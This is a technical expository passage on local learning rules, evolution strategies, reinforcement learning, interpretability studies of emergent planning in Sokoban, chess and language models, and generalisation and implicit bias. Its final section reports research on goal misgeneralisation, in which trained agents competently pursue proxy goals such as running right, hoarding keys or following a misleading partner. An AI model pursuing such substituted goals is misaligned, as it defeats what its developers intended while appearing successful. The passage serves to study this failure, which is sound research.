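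The weakness of such methods is that they train each layer without regard to the layers above it. A layer may lose information that doesn't help with its own objective, even if a later layer could have combined it with something else to get the right answer. This is the same problem of foresight, except that it concerns later layers instead of later points in time.

Purely Hebbian deep networks go further and send the hidden layers no information about the labels. The units in a layer compete instead. In the strictest version only the most active unit learns from each input, so different units come to respond to different patterns. Nimmo and Mondragón built such a network for recognising images, with three layers that each look for small patterns anywhere in the picture. They tried 14 configurations. The best one combined strict competition, inhibition between neighbouring units and a rule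 from 1982 by Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro:

Δw = η · x · y · (y − θ)

A connection grows stronger when the unit's output y is above the threshold θ, and weaker when the output is positive but below it. This keeps the weights from growing without limit.

After the Hebbian layers had learned, Nimmo and Mondragón froze them and trained a final layer to assign the labels. They used backpropagation for this, but with a single layer there is nothing to send back, because the error is already available at the output. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the results were:

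| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Earlier three-layer Hebbian network with strict competition | 64.6% |
| Nimmo and Mondragón's Hebbian network | 75.2% |
| The same network with backpropagation throughout | 75.2% |
| SoftHebb, in which all units learn to some degree | nearly 80% |

The Hebbian network also reached 98% on MNIST and 69.5% on STL-10, another set of photographs.

This is surprising given Baldi and Sadowski's argument and their report that every purely local scheme they tried on MNIST failed. But their argument only rules out reaching an optimum, and a network can classify images well without being at one. The example with one middle unit was unusually restrictive because the unit could keep only one of the two inputs. With two middle units that compete, the layer could keep both inputs, and the output layer could use whichever one the target required. A wide Hebbian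 layer can succeed in the same way if it keeps most of the information in the image and makes the classes easier to separate.

That stops working when the important information is faint, or when there is too much of it to keep. The tie at 75.2% also comes from a small network after only 20 passes through the data, and much larger networks trained with backpropagation score well over 95% on the same photographs. Nimmo and Mondragón note that Hebbian networks with sparse activity have tended to get worse with each added layer, whereas backpropagation gains most from added depth.

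### One score for every connection

Evolution strategies send back the least of all, a single number for the whole network. They add a small random nudge to every weight, measure how well the altered network does, and repeat this for a population of different nudges. Each weight then moves by the average of its nudges, weighted by the scores:

θ(new) = θ(old) + α · (1/N) · Σₙ Rₙ · εₙ

Here N is the size of the population, εₙ is the list of nudges in trial n, Rₙ is that trial's score, and α is the learning rate. In Elster's account of natural selection, each successful mutation spreads through the population before the next one is tested. An evolution strategy instead blends all the mutations, good and bad, at once.

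In the chain, both connections can estimate their slopes from the same number, the change in loss. Nudging both weights up by 0.1 gives a loss of 2.29, and nudging both down by 0.1 gives 1.69, so the loss rises by about 3 per unit of nudge. When the weights are nudged in opposite directions instead, the loss rises by about 5 per unit as w₁ goes up and w₂ goes down. The first weight went up in both comparisons, so its estimated slope is the average of 3 and 5, which is 4. The second went up in one and down in the other, so its estimate is half of 3 − 5, which is −1. Backpropagation found the same slopes.

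A connection needs only its own nudges and the scores, which are the same for every connection. This satisfies the looser definition of locality that allows a signal broadcast to the whole brain, as long as each connection somehow keeps a record of its nudges.

Two pairs of trials were enough for two weights, but in a large network the estimate for each weight is noisy because every score also reflects the nudges to all the other weights. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that if the score is close to linear and each nudge is tried in both directions, the squared error of the estimate is about W/N times the squared length of the gradient, where W is the number of weights and N is the number of nudges. With a million weights and a thousand nudges, the error is about thirty times as long as the gradient.

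Trials can run in parallel, however, which makes large numbers of them more practical. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces EGGROLL, a method that greatly reduces the computation each trial needs. It draws one random number for each row and each column of a weight matrix, then sets each weight's nudge by multiplying the numbers for its row and column. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns then needs 8,192 random numbers rather than 16.8 million, one for each weight. The computers running the trials exchange only scores, because each can recreate the others' nudges from a shared random seed. For models with a billion weights and large populations of trials, EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies.

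Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576. The model uses only whole numbers, which would make backpropagation awkward. It needed an average of 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, where lower is better, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with backpropagation. The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, since the two models have different designs and the transformer used SGD instead of Adam, the usual choice. The result still shows that one score per trial can be enough to train a language model from random weights. The large population was essential, and Sarkar and colleagues consider methods with only one or two trials per update unsuitable for this kind of training.

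They also worked out when the average update matches the gradient. If each of d weights gets a nudge of typical size σ, the whole nudge has a length of about σ√d. For a billion weights and σ = 0.001, that is about 32, even though each weight changes very little. The average update approaches the gradient as d grows only if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, which keeps the score close to linear over the whole nudge. With larger nudges, curvature also affects the update, and on some functions it makes the update grow without limit. In Kaya and Hashemi's experiments on two small language models, making the nudges four times larger cut the average reward by 70% to 100%.

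Another risk of EGGROLL's row-and-column nudges is that their average update, like the combined motion of two learners with opposed losses, may not be the gradient of any objective. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a function on which EGGROLL's average update pushes the weights away from a maximum of the score. This can't happen on a quadratic function, where the average update is exactly the gradient.

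The risk seems small in real networks. Kaya and Hashemi applied 8,192 nudges to small blocks of a language model and compared the average update with the gradient from backpropagation. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.980 and 0.984. By their formula, sampling error alone would lower it to about 0.98, so any other distortion accounts for little of the gap.

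Evolution strategies have done best at fine-tuning, where a model has already learned most of what it needs. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every weight in models with up to eight billion weights, using only 30 trials per update. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more trials per update for far smaller networks. The task, Countdown, is to make a target number from a few given numbers using arithmetic, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

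They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods. These let the model generate answers and then use backpropagation to make the words in high-scoring answers more likely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with GRPO generating 30 answers to each problem:

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
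| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution run, which makes the gap more impressive. But Countdown is a narrow test. On a wider set of reasoning tasks, Sarkar and colleagues describe EGGROLL only as competitive with GRPO.

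By Baldi and Sadowski's estimate, 30 trials on seven billion weights give a step less than a ten-thousandth as useful as a gradient step of the same length. The method probably still works because most directions hardly affect what a pretrained model does on a given task, so random movement in them does little harm while the small useful part of each step adds up. A model with random weights has far more to learn, which would explain why training from scratch took such large populations.

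Later improvements have come mostly from using trials more efficiently. EGGROLL normally tries every nudge in both directions. Kaya and Hashemi try each nudge once and compare its score with the average of the others, which leaves time for more updates. In about 29 hours of training a model with 14 billion weights, this allowed 523 updates instead of 200 and raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 44.7% to 52.8%. They didn't run backpropagation on the same problems, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by training with a single score instead.

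Fine-tuning also suits evolution strategies because backpropagation loses part of its advantage there. A Countdown answer is either right or wrong, so the score has no exact gradient with respect to the words. PPO and GRPO must estimate which words in a long answer contributed to the score before backpropagation can adjust the weights. An evolution strategy skips that step because it scores each altered set of weights on the entire answer it produces.

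## How training without foresight produces systems that plan

Elster traces people's ability to wait and use indirect strategies to natural selection, which can do neither. He explains that a particular decision, such as an investment, comes from a general capacity for solving problems, and that this capacity comes from natural selection. Selection therefore only had to favour the small changes that built up the capacity, not investing itself.

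Elster offers this as a belief, and nobody can rerun the evolution of the human brain to check it. Trained networks are easier to study because researchers can save a network at many stages of training, look for plans in its activity, and alter that activity to test whether the plans affect what the network does.

### How value spreads back from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its actions, and the reward for a good action may come much later. Temporal-difference learning deals with the delay by keeping an estimate V(s), for each state s, of the reward still to come. When the learner moves from s to the next state s′ and receives a reward r, the estimate changes:

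new V(s) = V(s) + α · (r + γ · V(s′) − V(s))

Here α is the learning rate, and γ is the discount, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The update shifts V(s) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It uses only a single move.

Suppose the learner passes through states A, B and C in order and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. The discount is 0.9, and the learning rate is 1, so each estimate jumps straight to its target. All the estimates start at 0:

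| After pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The value spreads back one state per pass. After three passes, the estimate for A reflects a reward three moves away, although every update involved only neighbouring states.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, extends this to choices. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state, and the target uses the best action available in the next state:

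new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Now suppose the learner can stop at A for a reward of 0.5 or go on, which gives an immediate reward of −0.2. Going on is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.61, so the learner should turn down the 0.5 and accept the initial loss. This combines waiting with an indirect strategy, and Q-learning learns to do it through local updates. But after one try, the estimate for going on is −0.2. A learner that always took the action with the higher estimate would stop at A every time after that and never discover that going on is worth 0.61. It must sometimes take actions with lower estimates, which a designer usually arranges by making some choices random.

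With enough exploration, the estimates can settle only at the correct values. Suppose every estimate is within some distance e of its correct value. The best estimate for the next state is then also within e of the correct one, and the discount reduces the error in the target to at most 0.9e. Updating every estimate once therefore cuts the largest error by at least 10%, and 44 rounds cut it to less than 1% of its original size.

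When outcomes are partly random, each target is noisy, so the learning rate must also shrink. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning then converges to the correct values with probability 1. Their theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount below 1, and outcomes that depend only on the current state and action. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. Always taking the action with the highest final estimate is an optimal policy, so no other policy earns more discounted reward on average.

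The proof requires a separate entry for every state and action, which is impossible in a game with more positions than any computer could store. A network that shares weights between states avoids this problem, but the guarantee no longer holds. For example, two states could have estimated values w and 2w, so that a single weight sets both. If all rewards are zero, the correct w is 0. If w starts at 1, a move from the first state to the second has a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and with a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 1.08. The first estimate is then closer to the old target, but the update has also raised the target to 1.944. After 100 such updates, w is about 2,200 times its original size.

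Updates from the second state would prevent this. If the next move ends the game, the target there is 0, and each update multiplies w by 0.6, which more than cancels the 8% growth. The runaway growth requires three things together: shared weights, targets that use the learner's own estimates (bootstrapping), and data from behaviour that differs from the policy being evaluated (off-policy data). Here, the data leaves out the second move. Many systems combine all three and still train well, but no general theorem guarantees this.

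### From stored values to plans

The learner at A gives up 0.5 for a later gain without planning, because its table of values stores the consequences of earlier passes. If someone removed the reward at C, the learner would keep giving up the 0.5 until updates had lowered the values back through the table to A, whereas a planner that knew about the change could stop at once. Farsighted behaviour is therefore weak evidence of planning, and researchers have to look inside the system to find out whether it plans.

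In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say a planner must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result. They looked for all three abilities in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network's units form a grid that matches the board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move. It learned from rewards alone and was not given a simulator of the game or a search procedure.

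Bush and colleagues looked for plans by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activity. For each square, the probes predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. They did far better than similar probes that received only the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network fifteen extra rounds of computation.

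A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activity. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. They then added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route, with random patterns of similar strength for comparison:

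| Route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probes showed the network's whole route switching to the longer one within a few moves. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the change only blocked the short route square by square, which is plausible because the researchers repeated the "never" pattern at every step. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which an unworkable route appeared and then a better one replaced it.

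*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later showed how this happens in the same type of network. It inspected the network's channels directly, without probes. Each channel is a map of the board with one number per square. In 59 of the 96 channels, called path channels, a high number on a square meant that a box or the player would leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous move cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to only 37 of them cut it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

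The weights between the path channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so a different route can grow. Where two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it could sustain longer routes and solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4.

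This is stronger evidence than the probes provide, because it explains how the routes form and predicts what a change to the weights will do. The explanation is still partial, and 21 channels had no clear meaning. The mechanism resembles the three-state chain, where value spread backwards one state at a time. In the chain this took repeated passes of training, while the Sokoban network does it on each new board with its weights fixed.

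Bush and colleagues also checked when the plans appeared, using copies of the network saved after every million moves of early training. Extra computing time helped reliably only once the probes could find well-formed routes. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the routes predicted the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. That network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which used up moves but gave it time to compute a better solution, and the researchers showed that training rewards this.

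### Looking ahead in chess

Chess players often sacrifice a piece to win the game a few moves later, which is an indirect strategy in Elster's sense. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied how the chess program Leela finds such moves. Leela normally searches through many continuations with the help of a neural network, but Jenner and colleagues tested the network alone, which computes its move in a single pass.

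The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its internal activity for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though nothing happens on h4 until two moves later.

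The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board, then copied the activity for one square into its run on the real board. At one layer, doing this for the square of the third move cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

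They also traced the information's path. Attention heads carry information between squares, and one head often linked the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting that link to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe with the same structure as this link predicted the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the probe was used on a network with random weights.

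Jenner and colleagues found evidence that the network works out what a later move does, rather than just recognising familiar patterns such as a sacrifice followed by a rook on the open file. Their test used heads whose links follow the moves of one type of piece. In the example, they would cut the links in the rook heads that carry information out of h4, so the network could still represent the rook's move but not its effects. This lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while cutting links in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

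That makes pure pattern recognition unlikely for these puzzles, but they are a hard and unusual selection, and the experiments followed only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible lines, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier tests on puzzles whose solutions the network appears to find and then lose, and argues that learned habits override the look-ahead in those cases.

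The chess evidence has a further weakness as a test of Elster's claim. According to Jenner and colleagues, this version of the network learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's search. Every training step was local, but the network learned from the output of a program that explicitly looks ahead. The Sokoban network did not, so it is the better test.

### What later words teach earlier ones

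A language model learns to predict the next token. This seems to reward only the prediction at hand, but the design of a transformer gives training another effect. At each position in a text, the model computes a set of internal values, and the computations at later positions can use them. Changing what the model computes at the third word can therefore change the loss at the tenth. The full gradient includes both effects:

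gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ (slope of the loss at j with respect to the computation at i), for all j ≥ i

The terms with j = i reward good predictions of the next token, while those with j > i reward anything that helps predict later tokens, even if it doesn't help predict the next one.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much these later terms matter by removing them, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use computations from earlier tokens, but training never adjusts those computations to help with later tokens. If it does as well as an ordinary model, the computations that help with the present token also happen to help later. If it does worse, the ordinary model must be preparing for later tokens, which they call pre-caching.

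The first experiment used a task in which preparation helps. The model receives a random number x at each position and usually has to repeat it, but occasionally it must give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. Computing sin(10x) when x arrives doesn't help with the current answer, but computing ten sines at once later is very hard for a small network. When the sum came up at 1% of positions, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.096, while myopic training reached 1.10, hardly better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary model computed each sine in advance, although about 90% of them would never be needed.

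On real text the difference was small. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model with no access to earlier positions reached 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94% of the reduction in loss that context provides. But in a separate set of models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the gap grew with model size. Those models had already gone through ordinary training before the myopic phase, so part of their gap may come from having to undo the effects of that earlier training.

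A model can also hold information about the future for a third reason, which Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position may also appear at others where it isn't. Rofin and colleagues measured this in a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Such models track the whole board, including squares that make no difference to the next move. For those squares, circuit sharing had a clear effect on what the model learned (a 95% interval of 2.93 to 9.91 on the paper's scale), and the later terms had a smaller one (0.55 to 3.05). The effect of predicting the next move itself was indistinguishable from zero.

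When a probe can predict a later word from a model's current activity, the model may be preparing for that word, computing something for the current word that also helps with the later one ("breadcrumbs"), or running a computation that training developed for another position. Even preparation isn't necessarily planning, because a model can store a value such as a sine for later use without choosing steps that lead to a goal.

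### Writing towards a rhyme

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes a stricter test for planning in language models. The model must represent a word it will produce later, and that representation must cause it both to produce the word (forward planning) and to write the words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" before it writes "is", but it would write "is" even without that representation, so there is no backward planning.

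The best-known example of both comes from experiments by Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), which Hanna and Ameisen describe. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote the second line, a feature for "rabbit" (a pattern of activity with a recognisable meaning) was already active. When the researchers altered this feature, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. A model that looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line wouldn't behave this way.

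Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same abilities in open models from the Qwen-3 family. Their simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, "accountant". The largest model they examined in detail, with 14 billion weights, chose "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct. The two smallest always chose "a". Switching off features for the later word made the larger models worse at choosing "an", and making those features five times stronger made the models much better at it.

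The "accountant" feature seems to raise the probability of "an" mostly through other features. When the researchers changed it while holding all the others fixed, most of the effect disappeared. Another task provides some evidence against the idea that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. In that task, models had to choose between "is" and "are" before stating a number, and those below 14 billion weights could often work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog".

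Rhyming was harder. The 14-billion model completed about 60% of couplets with a full rhyme, and changing its rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, but they didn't prepare for it. While the changed features still applied, the model reached the new rhyme as often from its original second line as from the altered one. This means it planned forward to the rhyme but didn't plan backward by choosing earlier words to set it up. Most of the time it represented the required sound and selected a matching word near the end of the line.

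Other work reports more planning in models of similar size. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses a similar two-part definition and finds evidence of implicit planning for rhymes and for answers to questions in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a model where a probe can detect the coming rhyme from places where swapping in the activity for another rhyme changes the output. Only the second result shows that the model uses the information, and neither result alone shows that the words before the rhyme prepare for it.

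Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language training puts little pressure on models to plan backward. If a model in training predicts "a" where the text has "an", its next prediction still starts from the correct "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. They expect reinforcement learning to create more pressure to plan, because there the model does have to continue from its mistakes, as a Sokoban player does after pushing a box to the wrong place. The models they studied are small by current standards, and planning increased with size, so their results can't rule out longer plans in larger models.

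### Foresight in the process and in its product

In all these cases, training uses outcomes that have already happened. A Sokoban update uses rewards from moves the player has already made, and a language model's update uses text that someone has already finished. Training therefore needs no foresight to strengthen a computation that helped with what came next. When the network faces a new board or an unfinished couplet, the same computation runs before the outcome exists, so it works as foresight.

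A planner still has to develop through weight changes that each help immediately. The Sokoban mechanism probably can develop this way, because a route of two squares helps with the next move, and each further square helps a little more. The weaker planning features in the mid-sized Qwen models suggest that planning can be useful before it is complete. If a planning mechanism were worthless until all its parts were in place, gradient descent would be as unlikely to find it as to learn the parity of a large hidden subset.

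Weight updates also don't gain foresight when the network learns to plan. The Sokoban network can make moves that don't help immediately in order to solve the level later, but it plans only how to move boxes and doesn't plan changes to its own weights. A network that plans 50 moves ahead can therefore remain at a poor local minimum of its training loss.

These experiments support the second step of Elster's explanation, in which a process that can't wait or take an indirect route produces something that can. They don't yet show the general capacity he had in mind. The Sokoban network plans within one game, and Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and for rhymes. The models seemed to acquire these mechanisms piece by piece, according to how much each reduced the loss. Whether a system that plans in this way also has a goal is a separate question.

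## When success in training is not a good outcome

A network can plan well toward the wrong goal, even when its training loss is low. Wide networks usually reach a very low loss, but many different weight settings do so equally well, and these may give very different answers on new data.

### Perfect fits that fail on new data

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that a network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new data. They replaced the label of every training image in CIFAR-10 with one of the ten categories, chosen at random, then trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. One network, with about 1.6 million weights, fitted all 50,000 training images whether the labels were true or random. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels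 and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is no better than guessing.

Training on random labels was only slightly slower. The networks also fit images of pure noise. On the larger ImageNet dataset, one network learned 95.2% of a million random labels drawn from a thousand categories. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d inputs each, which comes to only about 103,000 weights for CIFAR-10.

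*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this shows the limits of what an architecture can fit are too loose to explain why trained networks do well on new data, not that deep networks generalise badly. Regularisation, which favours simpler solutions, doesn't fully explain it either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off two common forms, accuracy on new images fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. The remaining question is why a perfect fit to the data is so often harmless, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls the generalisation puzzle.

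One popular answer credits SGD with a preference for simple solutions. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested this by changing where training starts. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, using several copies of each image with some pixels blanked out. They then trained it on the true labels in the ordinary way. The table gives its accuracy on new images, compared with the same network started from random weights:

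| Training on the true labels | From random weights | After random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With altered copies of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With altered copies and the penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

In every case, the network fitted essentially all the training images. Plain SGD can therefore reach one perfect fit that is nearly 29 percentage points less accurate on new images than another. It moved the weights by about 95% of their final length when it started from random weights, but by only about a fifth when it started after training on random labels, which was just enough to correct the training answers.

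Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought. This is compatible with Zhang's results, which came from the usual random starts. But momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, repaired nearly all the damage by itself, even though it doesn't penalise complicated solutions. At the setting they used, repeated steps in one direction grow to about ten times their normal length, so longer steps may explain part of the recovery.

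Random labels are not always harmful. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then on a different set of images, and found that the first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it. The harm came from later layers that had become too specialised.

### What the update rule prefers

A model with two weights shows why the starting point can matter so much. Suppose it has one training example, with inputs (2, 1) and a target of 5, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit perfectly. With a squared loss, every step of gradient descent changes w₁ twice as much as w₂. Descent ends at (2, 1), the shortest solution, if it starts from (0, 0), but at (1, 3) if it starts from (−1, 2).

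For the new input (1, −2), the first of these solutions predicts 0 and the second predicts −5. The starting weights (−1, 2) also predicted −5, and descent left that prediction unchanged because the training example contains no information about this input. A small penalty on large weights would gradually shrink it toward 0, which may be how the penalty helped in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

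Researchers call the tendency of an update rule to favour some solutions over others its implicit bias. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked it out for linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and answer yes if the total is positive. Take the score of an example to be this total, with its sign reversed if the right answer is no. A typical loss is then

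L(w) = Σ exp(−score)

Suppose some set of weights gets every training example right. Doubling those weights doubles every score and lowers the loss, so the loss has no lowest point and the weights grow forever. But only their direction affects the answers. Soudry and colleagues proved that, from any start and with a small enough learning rate, this direction approaches the one with the maximum margin. That is the classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. After t steps the weights are

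w(t) = ŵ · ln t + remainder

where ŵ is the shortest list of weights that gives every example a score of at least 1. The remainder becomes negligible compared with the first term.

The exponential in the loss produces this result. If the examples nearest the boundary have a score of 10 and another has a score of 20, each of the nearest ones contributes about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as much to the slope as the other one. The steps therefore come almost entirely from the nearest examples, and the weights end up as a combination of those examples alone. Together with the requirement that every other example lies further away, this identifies the maximum-margin classifier.

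Take two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2), for which the right answer is yes. Any two positive weights get both right, and the margin is largest when w₂ is half of w₁. If descent starts at zero and takes very small steps, the weights are

w₁ = ln(1 + t)  and  w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t)

where t is now the number of steps times the learning rate:

| t | Loss | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.65 |
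| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 0.55 |

The classifier gets both training examples right from the first step, but its answer for a new input, (1, −1), changes from no to yes at t = 2. The ratio is still 10% too high when the loss is about one millionth. In general, the loss shrinks as 1/t, while the error in the direction shrinks only as 1/ln t. Soudry and colleagues suggest this is why further training can improve a classifier that already makes no mistakes on its training data.

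They also note that Adam has a different bias. The theory is much less complete for deep networks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports the same maximum-margin bias for deep networks whose units are all linear. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) lists extensions by Chizat and Bach to networks with one hidden layer, and by Lyu and Li to deep networks with ReLU-like units.

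Lyu and Li's theorem applies only if multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, a condition that ordinary skip connections break. It also guarantees only a stationary point of the margin problem, and that point may not have the largest margin. Still, their experiments fit the theory. *Position* (2026) reports that the margins of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR kept growing after the networks fit the training data perfectly.

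### How shortcuts win

A preference for large margins is useful only if the right features produce the margin. Suppose a linear classifier has to recognise cows, and every cow in its training photographs is standing on grass. In each photograph of a cow, the input for cow shape is 1 and the input for grass is 3. In every other photograph, these inputs are −1 and −3.

Each step of gradient descent from zero then raises the weight on grass three times as much as the weight on shape. Since the grass input is also three times as large, grass contributes nine times as much as shape to the total. A cow on a beach has a shape input of 1 and a grass input of −3, so the classifier labels it as not a cow. More training would not help, because these weights already have the maximum margin.

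Relying on grass also slows the learning of other features. As the loss falls, its slope with respect to the weight on shape also shrinks, even though the network has learned little about shape. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation.

Counterexamples can eventually correct the mistake. If 1% of the training photographs show a cow without grass or grass without a cow, the maximum-margin classifier does not use grass at all. But descent still learns about grass first, because that lowers the average loss fastest. With the same exponential loss and very small steps, it gets the unusual photographs wrong until t is about 44. If only one photograph in 10,000 is unusual, it gets them wrong until t is about 4,900. Until then, the classifier is right on 99% or 99.99% of its training data, so an engineer who stopped training when the results looked good could easily stop too early.

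### Agents that pursue the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, a shortcut can look like a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

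When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually without collecting the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues something other than what its training was meant to teach. The reward was correct, but during training, running to the right earned as much reward as seeking the coin.

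Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common. The variety of the other levels hadn't helped, because the coin was always at the end of them.

The training method used an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no measurable difference. The researchers then built levels in which the agent could pass through that wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept running right, leaving the place the critic rated highest. One training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, moving right for the actor and the end wall for the critic.

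Other substitutes came from objects and their features. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful it went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such substitutes are easier to learn when they depend on simpler features or, like the keys, occur more often than the reward.

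*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that researchers found by accident. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and during training it could follow an expert that visited them in the right order. The researchers later replaced the expert with a partner that always visited them in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of ability rather than goal misgeneralisation.

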